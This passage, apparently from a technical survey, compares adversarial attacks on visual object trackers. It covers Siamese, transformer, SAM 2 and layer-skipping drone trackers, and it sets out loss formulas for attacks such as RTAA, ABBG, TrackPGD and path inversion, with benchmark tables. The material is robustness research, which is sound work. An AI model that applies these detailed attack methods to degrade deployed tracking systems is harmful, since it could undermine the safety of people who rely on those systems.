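| DiMP | 0.664 → 0.363 | 0.569 → 0.371 | 0.606 → 0.424 |
| MixFormer | 0.690 → 0.388 | 0.702 → 0.443 | 0.720 → 0.548 |
| TransT | 0.678 → 0.464 | 0.642 → 0.458 | 0.723 → 0.586 |
| OSTrack | 0.676 → 0.374 | 0.691 → 0.492 | 0.708 → 0.491 |
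| SeqTrack | 0.687 → 0.386 | 0.698 → 0.430 | 0.745 → 0.512 |

AMGA generates its noise using eight convolutional classifiers, and the noise harms trackers from every family tested. Transfer therefore does not require a shared type of output head, since classifiers do not predict boxes, or a shared type of feature network, since some of the harmed trackers extract their features with transformers.

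No tracker family is consistently the most vulnerable. On OTB100, SiamCAR loses the smallest share of its success, 21 per cent, and DiMP and OSTrack lose the most, about 45 per cent. On LaSOT, however, SiamCAR loses 51 per cent and OSTrack 29 per cent. Ranking these trackers by robustness on a single benchmark would therefore be misleading.

Blurring the perturbation strengthens this attack too. Without blur, AMGA lowers the success of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 by 0.154. A light blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the drop to 0.259, and stronger blurs of 1 and 2 bring it back down to 0.219 and 0.166. Light blurring may help because it removes fine detail specific to the networks on which the attacker computed the perturbation, while heavy blurring also removes some of the harmful noise. The main results use a blur of 1, which gives an SSIM of 0.906.

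It is unclear which frames AMGA changes. According to the description of the experiments, the altered image replaces the initial frame, which would make AMGA a template attack. But the paper also reports a speed of 1.1 frames a second, slower than the 1.5 it gives for the IoU attack, which makes sense only if the attacker computes new noise throughout the video. This matters when comparing AMGA with other attacks, because a template attack with these results would be much more practical than one that must keep computing noise.

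The text-guided attack in *Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* exploits trackers' tendency to confuse the target with lookalikes, a weakness that may be common to all designs. It uses the target's general category to pick lookalike regions from several frames, whereas earlier methods picked regions at random. It then combines the text description with the target's detailed appearance to decide which features of the search region to disturb. The experiments cover several types of tracker and several benchmarks. Because the attack works on features, an attacker without access to the victim would have to compute them with another network, and the results would again depend on how closely that network's features resemble the victim's.

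## Siamese and transformer trackers under the same attacks

Most attack papers test their methods mainly on Siamese trackers, so they give little basis for comparing these with transformer trackers. In 2024, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues compared the two directly. They ran four published attacks on three transformer trackers (TransT, MixFormer and ROMTrack), two Siamese trackers (SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN) and two discriminative trackers (DiMP and PrDiMP), using the official code for each.

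### Which attacks could run on which trackers

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran SPARK and RTAA as white-box attacks and the IoU attack as a query attack. For the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA), they reused generators trained on SiamRPN++, so CSA was a transfer attack on all of these trackers.

| Attack | ROMTrack | MixFormer | TransT | DiMP and PrDiMP | SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
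| SPARK | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| RTAA | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| IoU attack | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CSA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

SPARK and RTAA need a list of candidate boxes with scores and corrections, which only TransT and the two Siamese trackers output. MixFormer, for example, gives a single score for its final box. The study does not test CSA on DiMP or PrDiMP, on the grounds that these trackers have no template and search region.

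A "no" means only that the attack's published objective does not fit the tracker's output. The tracker may still be easy to attack, and other researchers have tested three of the missing combinations. Jia and colleagues applied RTAA to DiMP with DiMP's own training loss, and DiMP's success score on OTB100 fell from 0.686 to 0.064. In *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024) used RTAA to cut MixFormer's average overlap on GOT-10k from 0.716 to 0.048, though they do not explain how they adapted the false labels to MixFormer's output. Yan and colleagues tested CSA's noise on DiMP in 2020 and found a small effect.

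Training a tracker requires a loss, and an attacker with full access can use that loss to attack it. It is therefore misleading to call MixFormer "not susceptible" to SPARK and RTAA through its own gradients, as Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues do. *TrackPGD* (2024) describes another attack, which uses the object mask and so works only on trackers that output one.

### Results on GOT-10k

The table shows each tracker's average overlap without an attack and the percentage of it that each attack removed.

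| Tracker | No attack | CSA | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 1.8 | 18.1 | – | – |
| TransT | 0.723 | 6.1 | 26.4 | 81.1 | 93.4 |
| MixFormer | 0.696 | 8.3 | 10.2 | – | – |
| PrDiMP | 0.645 | – | 9.3 | – | – |
| DiMP | 0.602 | – | 8.8 | – | – |
| SiamRPN | 0.406 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 31.3 | 92.1 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.389 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 34.4 | 90.5 |

RTAA reduces the overlap of all three trackers it attacks to below 0.05, so it is too strong to show which design is more robust. Under SPARK, TransT's overlap falls to 0.137, compared with 0.279 for SiamRPN. TransT, the only transformer that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked with SPARK, also lost more than twice as large a share of its overlap as either Siamese tracker. In the slides for their talk, they nevertheless describe transformers as generally more resistant than other trackers, right after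 mentioning SPARK and RTAA.

The size of that gap is doubtful, though. In Guo and colleagues' tests on OTB100, SPARK nearly disabled an AlexNet-based SiamRPN tracker. The benchmarks and measures differ, but a loss of 31 per cent is surprisingly small beside that result, so the set-up may have weakened SPARK on the Siamese trackers.

CSA did little harm to any tracker except DaSiamRPN. SiamRPN, a Siamese tracker, lost a smaller share of its performance than the transformer MixFormer, so the transformers' low losses are probably due to poor transfer rather than attention. Jia and colleagues also found that transfer depends on how similar two trackers are. They computed noise on SiamRPN++ with a version of RTAA designed for transfer and added it to the input of other trackers. On OTB100, the Siamese tracker SiamCAR lost about half its success, DiMP 22 per cent, RT-MDNet 20 per cent and TransT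 16 per cent. On LaSOT, however, TransT lost 33 per cent, about the same as DiMP and nearly twice as much as RT-MDNet.

### Relative and absolute losses

The IoU attack is the only one that ran on all seven trackers, but their ranking depends on the measure. The relative loss divides the drop in overlap by the clean score:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

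| Tracker | Overlap under the IoU attack | Absolute loss | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 0.625 | 0.071 | 10.2 |
| ROMTrack | 0.597 | 0.132 | 18.1 |
| PrDiMP | 0.585 | 0.060 | 9.3 |
| DiMP | 0.549 | 0.053 | 8.8 |
| TransT | 0.532 | 0.191 | 26.4 |
| SiamRPN | 0.364 | 0.042 | 10.3 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.320 | 0.069 | 17.7 |

SiamRPN ranks sixth by remaining overlap, fourth by relative loss and first by absolute loss. Absolute loss makes a tracker with a low clean score look more robust, because the tracker already misses the target in many frames and an attack cannot make it miss those frames again. The effect is stronger on a stricter measure, the share of frames with an overlap above 0.75. Under the IoU attack, SiamRPN's share rose from 0.101 to 0.107, while ROMTrack's fell from 0.702 to 0.536.

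The score under attack is more useful than the loss for choosing a tracker. ROMTrack loses a larger share of its overlap than SiamRPN, but its overlap under attack, 0.597, is still far higher than SiamRPN's without an attack. Losses are more useful for judging whether a design resists noise, if the trackers start from similar scores. ROMTrack and TransT do, and TransT loses clearly more.

The clean scores also reflect which trained network each tracker used, not just its design. MixFormer and ROMTrack used networks trained specifically for GOT-10k, while DaSiamRPN used one released for testing on OTB100.

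Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues rank ROMTrack first, TransT second and MixFormer third for robustness after both black-box attacks. This ranking matches the overlap that remains under CSA, but under the IoU attack MixFormer has the most overlap left and TransT has less than both discriminative trackers.

### Two transformer trackers under RTAA

Ye and colleagues attacked only MixFormer and TransT, but on three benchmarks.

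| Benchmark and measure | Tracker | No attack | CSA | IoU attack | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 success | MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.640 | 0.555 | 0.047 |
| OTB100 success | TransT | 0.690 | 0.661 | 0.625 | 0.018 |
| VOT2018 EAO | MixFormer | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.110 | 0.007 |
| VOT2018 EAO | TransT | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.160 | 0.014 |
| GOT-10k average overlap | MixFormer | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.554 | 0.048 |
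| GOT-10k average overlap | TransT | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.529 | 0.046 |

They report white-box attack success rates above 90 per cent, which appear to be relative losses, not shares of frames or videos. RTAA removed between 93 and 97 per cent of each score in the table. (The published text garbles the GOT-10k percentages, but the preprint of *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* (2024) lists them in the right order.)

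On VOT2018, RTAA raised the number of failures from 149 to 2,208 for MixFormer and from 72 to 1,278 for TransT. MixFormer therefore lasted only about 4 or 5 frames after each restart, and TransT about 11. However, MixFormer's clean EAO of 0.180 is lower than Nakka and Salzmann's figure for SiamFC, a much older and simpler tracker, so MixFormer may not have been running properly on this benchmark.

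Jia and colleagues tested RTAA on a wider range of designs. The table shows the percentage of success that each tracker lost.

| Tracker | OTB100 | UAV123 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 94.5 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| SiamCAR | 81.9 | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| RT-MDNet | 79.6 | 84.6 | 65.2 |
| DiMP | 90.7 | 92.1 | 76.6 |
| TransT | 76.2 | 75.0 | 77.4 |

In Jia and colleagues' results, TransT is the most resistant tracker on OTB100 and UAV123, but not on LaSOT. Its success score on OTB100 under attack is 0.164, nine times the 0.018 that Ye and colleagues found for the same tracker, attack and benchmark. Jia and colleagues used a budget of 10, while Ye and colleagues state none. Differences in the noise limit, the number of steps or the loss could contribute to the gap. This gap is larger than most gaps between trackers within either study, so small differences in robustness under RTAA mean little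 unless they were measured with the same program.

### How much the strength of the noise matters

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also tested SPARK and RTAA on TransT at five values of the budget ε, from 2.55 to 40.8, using UAV123. SPARK did the same damage at every value. RTAA did less damage at the two lowest values, and raising ε above 10.2 did not make it more effective. RTAA did more damage than SPARK at every value except the lowest.

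They suggest that noise inherited from earlier frames makes the attacks less sensitive to the budget. Their pseudocode for SPARK points to a more specific cause. It clips only the newest increment, then adds up to 30 earlier increments without clipping the total, which can therefore be many times larger than ε.

Their image-quality measurements support this reading. In one video, SPARK with a budget of 2.55 produced seven frames with an SSIM below 0.5, averaging 0.37. With the usual SSIM constants, changes of at most 2.55 could lower the value only to about 0.9, except in nearly black areas, so the noise in those frames must have been much stronger than the nominal limit. The average L1 norm of the noise, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, rose only from 176 to 184 when the budget increased sixteenfold, although the number of frames with an SSIM below 0.5 doubled from 7 to 14.

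The setting did not reliably control the strength of the noise, so the experiment does not show that TransT is unaffected by stronger noise. Jia and colleagues varied the perturbation limit for RTAA on SiamRPN++ and found that larger perturbations caused larger drops in performance.

The IoU attack limits the total noise in a frame, and changing this limit did affect the results for ROMTrack. On UAV123, ROMTrack's success fell from 69.7 per cent to 66.9 with a limit of 8,000, to 65.5 with the default of 10,000 and to 63.6 with 12,000. Raising the limit by half, from 8,000 to 12,000, more than doubled the loss, so the damage had not levelled off by 12,000.

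Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that ROMTrack is robust to this attack on UAV123. This conclusion holds for the attack as they ran it, with one part of the search capped at ten steps to save time. A better search can do far more damage, as Hou and colleagues' low-frequency attack did to the transformer tracker GRM.

The researchers set the cap because the IoU attack's running time was unpredictable. Sometimes the attack had not finished a single video after 48 hours, but when they restarted it from different random noise, it moved on to the next video in less than two hours. By comparison, at the speed Hou and colleagues measured for the IoU attack on GRM, an average OTB100 video would take about six minutes.

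Restarting may also bias the results because it discards starting points from which the search gets stuck. The study does not report how many videos needed a restart or how much the scores vary between random starts. Without a measure of that variation, readers cannot easily tell whether a difference of a few percentage points between two trackers is real.

### Boxes and masks

Some trackers output a mask of the target as well as a box. On VOT2022, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested TransT-SEG, a version of TransT that outputs masks, and MixFormerM, which passes MixFormer's result to a separate segmentation network called AlphaRefine. The table shows the percentage by which the attacks lowered each score. Negative numbers mean that the score rose.

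| Tracker and attack | EAO, box | EAO, mask | Accuracy, box | Accuracy, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG, CSA | 4.7 | 8.4 | −1.1 | 1.7 |
| TransT-SEG, IoU attack | 22.7 | 33.2 | −4.9 | 5.2 |
| TransT-SEG, RTAA | 83.3 | 86.6 | 8.7 | 28.8 |
| TransT-SEG, SPARK | 96.0 | 97.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 |
| MixFormerM, CSA | −1.7 | 4.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| MixFormerM, IoU attack | 18.8 | 39.1 | 4.4 | 17.3 |

The attacks lower mask scores more than box scores in almost every comparison, plausibly because noise can spoil parts of an outline while the box around it stays roughly right. MixFormerM's mask scores also depend on AlphaRefine, so they do not measure the robustness of the tracker alone. TransT-SEG's clean accuracy is 0.749 for masks but only 0.472 for boxes, so an attack has less to remove from the box score.

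Box accuracy sometimes rose under attack, which surprised Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues. This can happen because accuracy is averaged only over the frames before a failure, so an attack that makes the tracker fail earlier removes later, often harder frames from the average. The IoU attack raised TransT-SEG's box accuracy from 0.472 to 0.495 but reduced the share of the video that the tracker followed successfully from 0.772 to 0.569.

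SPARK was the strongest attack on TransT-SEG, reducing its EAO for bounding boxes to 0.012, compared with 0.058 under RTAA. On GOT-10k, however, RTAA damaged TransT more than SPARK. So even the ranking of two white-box attacks on closely related trackers can change with the benchmark and its protocol.

### Does stronger cross-attention make a tracker more robust?

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues argue that transformer trackers become more robust as the cross-attention between template and search region gets stronger. They rank TransT's cross-attention as the weakest of three trackers, MixFormer's as stronger and ROMTrack's as the strongest. If they are right, attacks should degrade TransT the most and ROMTrack the least.

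Their GOT-10k results only partly fit the argument. ROMTrack loses less than TransT under both black-box attacks, as predicted, but MixFormer does not rank where the argument predicts under either, losing the least of the three under the IoU attack and the most under CSA. DiMP, which finds its target with a learned filter instead of cross-attention, loses less than all three under the IoU attack. On VOT2022, the IoU attack removes a smaller share of MixFormerM's box EAO than of TransT-SEG's, as the argument predicts, but a larger share of its mask EAO.

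Ye and colleagues found that the IoU attack reduced TransT's overlap on GOT-10k by 26.5 per cent, almost exactly the earlier figure. But it reduced MixFormer's by 22.6 per cent, more than twice as much as in the other study. With that figure, the results for the three transformers would fit the prediction. On OTB100, however, the attack reduced MixFormer's success by 20 per cent and TransT's by only 9 per cent, which contradicts the prediction.

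A 2025 comparison with newer trackers gives the argument little support. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* computes its noise on image classifiers, and in its results TransT lost a smaller share of its score than MixFormer, OSTrack and SeqTrack on all three benchmarks, although the difference on LaSOT was negligible. TransT extracts its features with a convolutional network, as those classifiers do, so one might have expected the noise to affect it more.

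In the same results, transformers had no general advantage in relative terms. On GOT-10k, OSTrack and SeqTrack each lost a larger share of their overlap than SiamRPN++, but still scored higher under attack because they had started higher. A strong white-box attack removes most of that lead in score, as RTAA did with the drone tracker AVTrack in tests by Liang and colleagues.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of cross-attention, because the trackers also differ in their feature networks, training data, output heads and ways of updating the template. A fair test would train several versions of one tracker that differ only in how the template and search region exchange information, then attack each version through its own training loss with the same limit on total noise. The comparisons also leave out trackers based on SAM 2 and SAM 3.

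## Attacks designed for transformer trackers

SPARK and RTAA need scored candidates, which newer transformer trackers do not return. An attacker with full access can still compute gradients through any of the network's outputs or intermediate values, including the predicted box, mask, score map, attention weights, token features and, in trackers that run only some layers to save computation, the decisions about which layers to run.

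### Making up the missing candidates

The simplest substitute for a candidate list is an invented one. Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers*, build it from the tracker's single predicted box. At each gradient step they make 1,024 copies of the box, then shift and rescale each one at random:

$$x'_i = x + T_{x,i},\quad y'_i = y + T_{y,i},\quad w'_i = s_i w,\quad h'_i = s_i h$$

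The loss is the sum of the distances between the predicted box and the copies that overlap it most. The attack takes ten steps per frame with a budget of 10. The shifts lie between 0.1 and 0.4, presumably as fractions of the crop, and the scales between 0.7 and 0.9. Every false box is therefore smaller than the predicted one and displaced in the same direction, whereas RTAA's false boxes are displaced in all directions.

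The table shows average overlap on GOT-10k. TransT-M is a version of TransT that also outputs masks.

| Attack | TransT-M | ROMTrack | MixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.696 |
| IoU attack (queries only) | 0.587 | 0.597 | 0.625 |
| TrackPGD | 0.388 | – | – |
| RTAA | 0.173 | – | – |
| SPARK | 0.116 | – | – |
| ABBG | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

MixFormer and ROMTrack kept most of their overlap with the target under the IoU attack, but under ABBG their predicted boxes almost never overlap it. They appeared robust in earlier comparisons because those comparisons lacked a suitable gradient attack. Ye and colleagues had already reached a similar result on MixFormer by adapting RTAA.

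On UAV123, ABBG reduced TransT-M's success score to 0.024, compared with 0.056 under SPARK, but SPARK reduced precision slightly more. SPARK's noise was also less visible. On VOT2022, the altered search regions had an SSIM of 0.94 under SPARK, 0.90 under ABBG and 0.60 under RTAA.

### TrackPGD: labels from the mask

A tracker that outlines its target labels every pixel as target or background. *TrackPGD* uses these labels in place of the missing candidate labels. The attacker treats the previous frame's mask, $G$, as the correct mask for the current frame and tries to flip each pixel's label.

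The starting point is SegPGD, an attack on segmentation networks. For a predicted mask $M$ of $H$ by $W$ pixels, its loss is

$$L_{\text{Seg}}(M,G) = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}L_{\text{pos}} + \frac{\lambda}{HW}L_{\text{neg}}$$

where $L_{\text{pos}}$ is the cross-entropy over pixels that the network still labels correctly and $L_{\text{neg}}$ the cross-entropy over those it already labels wrongly. The weight λ changes from step to step. Without it, the wrong pixels would dominate, because their gradients are larger even though the attacker has little left to gain from them.

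TrackPGD subtracts the same loss computed on the inverted mask:

$$L_\Delta = L_{\text{Seg}}(M,G) - L_{\text{Seg}}(M,1-G)$$

Raising $L_\Delta$ pushes the prediction away from the correct mask and towards its inverse, much as RTAA does with candidate boxes. The inverted mask helps because it gives larger gradients when the network is confidently correct. For example, if the network gives a target pixel a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the pixel's raw score, before weighting, has a magnitude of only 0.01 for the ordinary loss but 0.99 for the inverted loss.

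Results on DAVIS2016, a set of videos with annotated masks, fit this explanation. MixFormerM had a mean mask overlap of 85.8 per cent without an attack. An attack using the correct mask alone lowered this to 52.9, using the inverted mask alone to 37.3, and using the difference between the two to 30.3.

The full loss adds two parts borrowed from training:

$$L = \lambda_1\,\alpha_t(1-p_t)^{\gamma}L_\Delta + \lambda_2\big(1-2\,\text{IoU}(M,G)\big)$$

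Here $p_t$ is the probability of the correct label, and the last term rises as the predicted mask overlaps less with $G$. The factor $(1-p_t)^\gamma$, known as focal weighting, helps train a network when target pixels are rare. In an attack, it partly counteracts SegPGD's weighting. With γ = 2, a common setting, a pixel whose correct label has a probability of 99 per cent gets a weight of 0.0001, so the factor gives the least weight to the pixels the attacker most needs to change.

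The attacker tunes $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and the direction of the gradient step separately for each tracker. The loss should determine the direction, so having to tune it suggests that the loss does not measure damage to every tracker in the same way.

### What TrackPGD actually attacks

*TrackPGD* covers three transformer trackers (MixFormerM, OSTrackSTS and TransT-SEG) and RTS, a discriminative tracker that segments the whole frame. The table gives mask results on VOT2022. Robustness is the share of the video that the tracker follows before failing, so higher is better.

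| Tracker and measure | No attack | IoU attack | TrackPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormerM, EAO | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| MixFormerM, accuracy | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| MixFormerM, robustness | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| OSTrackSTS, EAO | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| OSTrackSTS, accuracy | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| OSTrackSTS, robustness | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

These figures are weak evidence about transformers. OSTrackSTS, like MixFormerM, uses a separate network, AlphaRefine, to produce its masks, and TrackPGD alters only the crop that AlphaRefine receives, not the tracker's own search region. As expected, the attack ruins OSTrackSTS's masks, but the tracker follows its target almost as long as before. The IoU attack, which does disturb the tracker, reduces accuracy less than TrackPGD does and robustness much more.

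MixFormerM's robustness collapsed even though its tracking network also received clean images. Its masks may have become so poor that the benchmark counted them as failures, or the refined result may have put the next crop in the wrong place. Either way, the attacker needs access to the program's internals to alter one crop without the other.

TransT-SEG is a better test because a single network predicts both its box and its mask. On GOT-10k, TrackPGD reduced the tracker's average overlap from 0.719 to 0.139, compared with 0.120 for SPARK and 0.127 for RTAA. On UAV123, TransT-SEG's success score was 0.135 under TrackPGD, more than twice its score under either older attack. TrackPGD reduced RTS's score from 0.736 to 0.292 on GOT-10k and from 0.666 to 0.427 on UAV123. TrackPGD therefore extends white-box attacks to more trackers, but it is usually weaker than the older attacks on trackers where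 they also work.

### Colour and event cameras together

Chen and colleagues needed neither candidates nor masks to attack CEUTrack, which combines colour video with an event camera, because they used the tracker's own training loss. Let $e(y, y')$ be the training error of a prediction $y$ measured against an answer $y'$. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the noise, their loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = e(y,y_{\text{false}}) - e(y,y_{\text{true}}) - e(y,y_{\text{clean}})$$

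Lowering the loss moves the prediction towards a false position and away from both the true position and the tracker's clean prediction. The published update adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the loss, so an implementation has to subtract the sign instead. The formula for inheriting noise from the previous frame also has a reversed sign.

CEUTrack can process the event camera's output as images or as voxels, which are small cells in space and time. The attacker adds the same kind of noise to event images as to colour images. For voxels, the attacker fills unused slots in the input with false events and then shifts their coordinates along the gradient.

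The table shows CEUTrack's precision on COESOT, in per cent, depending on which input the attacker alters.

| Event data | No attack | Events only | Colour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.5 | 21.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Voxels | 75.8 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Voxels appear robust to attack only because CEUTrack hardly uses them. With voxels as its sole input, the tracker's precision was only 12.6 per cent even without an attack. Altering the colour frames alone disabled the tracker whichever kind of event data it used, so the event camera gave no protection.

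The effect of the attack on event images varies more between datasets. When the tracker used only event images, the attack reduced its precision on VisEvent from 52.8 to 39.4 per cent, not much lower than the 44.1 per cent under random noise.

### Attention and token features

The losses described so far change attention only as a side effect. An attacker can instead attack the attention logits directly, which are the values that enter the softmax. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) does this with detection transformers, which find all the objects in an image. The attacker takes the last encoder layer's logits on the clean image, replaces the rows for object tokens, and uses the result as a fixed target. The attacker then uses PGD to find noise that moves the attention at those tokens towards the target.

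One-stream trackers such as OSTrack process the template and search region together. In these trackers, the corresponding rows would be those in which search tokens attend to the template. Corrupting them would disrupt the comparison between template and search region that tracking depends on. Results on detectors cannot show how well this would work, because detectors have no template.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* uses attention to find out where a tracker is likely to go wrong. Its victim, SAM 2, brings back something like the missing candidate list, since it draws several masks per frame and keeps the one it rates highest. The attacker runs the tracker on clean and altered frames side by side and collects distractors, regions that could pass for the target, from three sources:

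- places on the clean frame whose features resemble the target more than its background
- rejected masks that lie outside the chosen one
- places outside the target that draw strong attention on the altered frame.

The attack then erases the mask on the target, encourages a mask on the distractors, and changes the features themselves. For a feature $q$ of the altered frame, the feature loss is

$$L_q = -\log\frac{\sum_{e\in E}\exp(\cos(q,e)/\tau_c)}{\sum_{e\in E}\exp(\cos(q,e)/\tau_c)+\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\cos(q,p)/\tau_c)}$$

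where $E$ holds stored distractor features, $P$ stored target features, and $\tau_c$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Lowering it makes the target's features look like those of the distractors.

With one perturbation per video and a budget of 8, the full attack lowered SAM 2's tracking quality, an overlap-based score, from 0.836 to 0.420. Erasing the mask alone lowered it only to 0.631. The score was 0.491 without the feature loss and 0.502 without the loss that encourages masks on the distractors.

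The sources of distractors matter as much as the losses. The score was 0.501 without the attention maps and 0.591 without the rejected masks. With feature similarity as the only source, it was 0.651, slightly worse for the attacker than erasing the mask without looking for distractors.

SAM 2 still stayed on its target in 73 per cent of frames. It followed something else in 11 per cent and wrongly reported the target as absent in 16 per cent. By these figures, SAM 2 withstands a perturbation reused for a whole video much better than MixFormer withstands new noise in every frame, but the gap may be due more to the different attacks than to the different trackers. The version of the attack that alters only the first frame is far stronger, because SAM 2 stores that frame in its memory.

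### Flipping the decisions to skip layers

AVTrack, the drone tracker that skips layers to save time, offers a target that ordinary transformers lack. Its network consists of a chain of blocks, and a small gate in front of most of them decides whether the block runs. Liang and colleagues describe the gate as a score $g(x)$, computed from the current features $x$ and compared with a threshold τ:

$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad f(x) = \pi(x)\,f_{\text{run}}(x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,f_{\text{skip}}(x)$$

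When the gate is closed, the features pass on unchanged, so $f_{\text{skip}}(x)=x$.

A hard threshold makes the output jump. Take features $x_0$ exactly on the threshold and step a tiny distance $h$ to either side of it. The two new points are only $2h$ apart, but the block runs at one and not at the other. As $h$ shrinks, the distance between the two outputs does not shrink to zero but approaches

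$$D = \lVert f_{\text{run}}(x_0)-f_{\text{skip}}(x_0)\rVert$$

The ratio of output change to input change is therefore about $D/2h$, which grows without limit. The function is not Lipschitz continuous, since no constant caps this ratio everywhere.

The argument proves that a jump exists, but not that ordinary video frames lie close to it. Liang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a small disturbance must grow as it passes through the network before it can flip most of the gates. Across four datasets, their attack flipped only 5 per cent of decisions in blocks 2 to 4, compared with 63 per cent in blocks 5 to 7 and 90 per cent in blocks 8 to 11.

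To flip them, the attacker works with each gate's logit $l$, the raw score that is positive when the block runs and negative when the tracker skips it. For $K$ gates and $T$ frames, the path-inversion loss is

$$L_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{sgn}\big(l^{\text{clean}}_{t,k}\big)\,l^{\text{adv}}_{t,k}$$

Lowering the loss pushes a gate's altered logit down, towards skipping, if the clean logit is positive, and up if the clean logit is negative. Like RTAA's loss, this loss has no lower bound.

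Liang and colleagues train a generator on this loss with nine-frame segments from LaSOT, keeping the tracker's parameters fixed. They add one loss that pushes the score map towards a uniform value, a second that makes the tokens' features less similar to their clean versions, and a penalty on visible changes. The generator also concentrates the noise on the tokens that receive the most attention.

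### Results on AVTrack

The comparison includes ICAttack, a 2026 method designed for trackers that combine colour and thermal video, and Nakka and Salzmann's universal perturbations. The perturbation budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale, and the speeds are for the DTB70 benchmark.

| Attack | Budget | DTB70 precision (%) | UAV123 precision (%) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
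| Ad2Attack | 8 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 49.7 |
| CSA | 8 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 17.0 |
| Nakka and Salzmann (2022) | 8 | 54.0 | 67.2 | 29.7 |
| FGSM | 8 | 53.3 | 60.8 | 11.2 |
| ICAttack | 6.4 | 38.0 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| RTAA | 8 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| Path inversion | 6.4 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 62.5 |

The attacks had unequal budgets, but path inversion had one of the smaller ones, so the difference does not explain its lead. RTAA, however, had a budget below the 10 that its designers used.

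On DTB70, the lead of Liang and colleagues' full method over RTAA is too small to rely on. In a separate test with a budget of 6.5, the full method left a precision of 19.6 per cent, slightly above RTAA's result, which means its attack was slightly weaker. On the other five benchmarks, it led RTAA by between 4 and 18 points. The speed advantage is much clearer, because path inversion adds about 3 milliseconds to each frame and RTAA adds about 200.

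Without the path-inversion loss, DTB70 precision under the attack was 52.7 per cent, about the same as after a single FGSM step. Precision was 34.0 per cent without the score-map loss and 17.5 per cent without the feature loss, so the feature loss contributes little.

Another experiment casts some doubt on how precisely these figures measure the effect of the path loss. When Liang and colleagues reduced the loss's weight to 0.1 instead of removing it, precision was 84.8 per cent, about the same as with no attack. A weak path loss should not be worse for the attacker than none, so one of the two training runs may have gone wrong.

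### Does the damage come from the wrong route?

Liang and colleagues also recorded which blocks the tracker ran on clean and altered images, then forced it to use the clean-image blocks on altered images and vice versa. The table shows the average success over six drone benchmarks.

| Image | Route | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 64.5 |
| Altered | clean | 54.2 |
| Clean | altered | 41.7 |
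| Altered | altered | 8.6 |

Restoring the clean route undoes 82 per cent of the damage, so the paper concludes that most of the damage comes from the route and not from corrupted features. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the wrong route alone causes 41 per cent of the damage and the noise alone causes 18 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent appears only when both occur together.

The noise was also designed to flip gates, so its weak effect on a fixed route does not mean that a tracker with fixed layers would be safe. An attacker would use different noise against such a tracker, and ABBG badly degrades tracking in MixFormer and ROMTrack, which have no gates to flip. To test whether skipping layers makes a tracker more fragile, researchers would have to compare AVTrack with a version that always runs every block, each under an attack designed for it.

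The attack also works on some other trackers that skip layers, if the attacker trains a new generator for each. On DTB70, it cut the precision of SGLATrack, which chooses one of its deep layers and skips the rest, from 84.4 to 11.1 per cent. LGTrack's precision fell less, from 84.0 to 47.7 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop partly to LGTrack having gates on only three blocks, less than a third of AVTrack's number, so more of its computation stays fixed. They also say LGTrack is a stronger tracker to begin with, but its clean scores on DTB70 are practically the same as AVTrack's.

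Noise made for one of these trackers works less well on the others, because each has its own gates and thresholds. Attacks that only make a network run more blocks are weaker still. SlowFormer, which makes efficient transformers do more computation, lowered AVTrack's precision on UAV123 only from 84.8 to 82.7 per cent.

### Evidence on OSTrack

There is little direct evidence on how attacks affect OSTrack, one of the best-known one-stream trackers. TrackPGD does not attack its tracking network, and *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* generates its noise using image classifiers rather than OSTrack's gradients. In the latter paper's tests on OTB100, random noise alone lowered OSTrack's success from 0.676 to 0.592, the largest drop among the seven trackers tested. Random noise thus accounts for more than a quarter of the attack's effect on OSTrack in that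 benchmark. On LaSOT and GOT-10k, however, other trackers lost more to random noise than OSTrack did.

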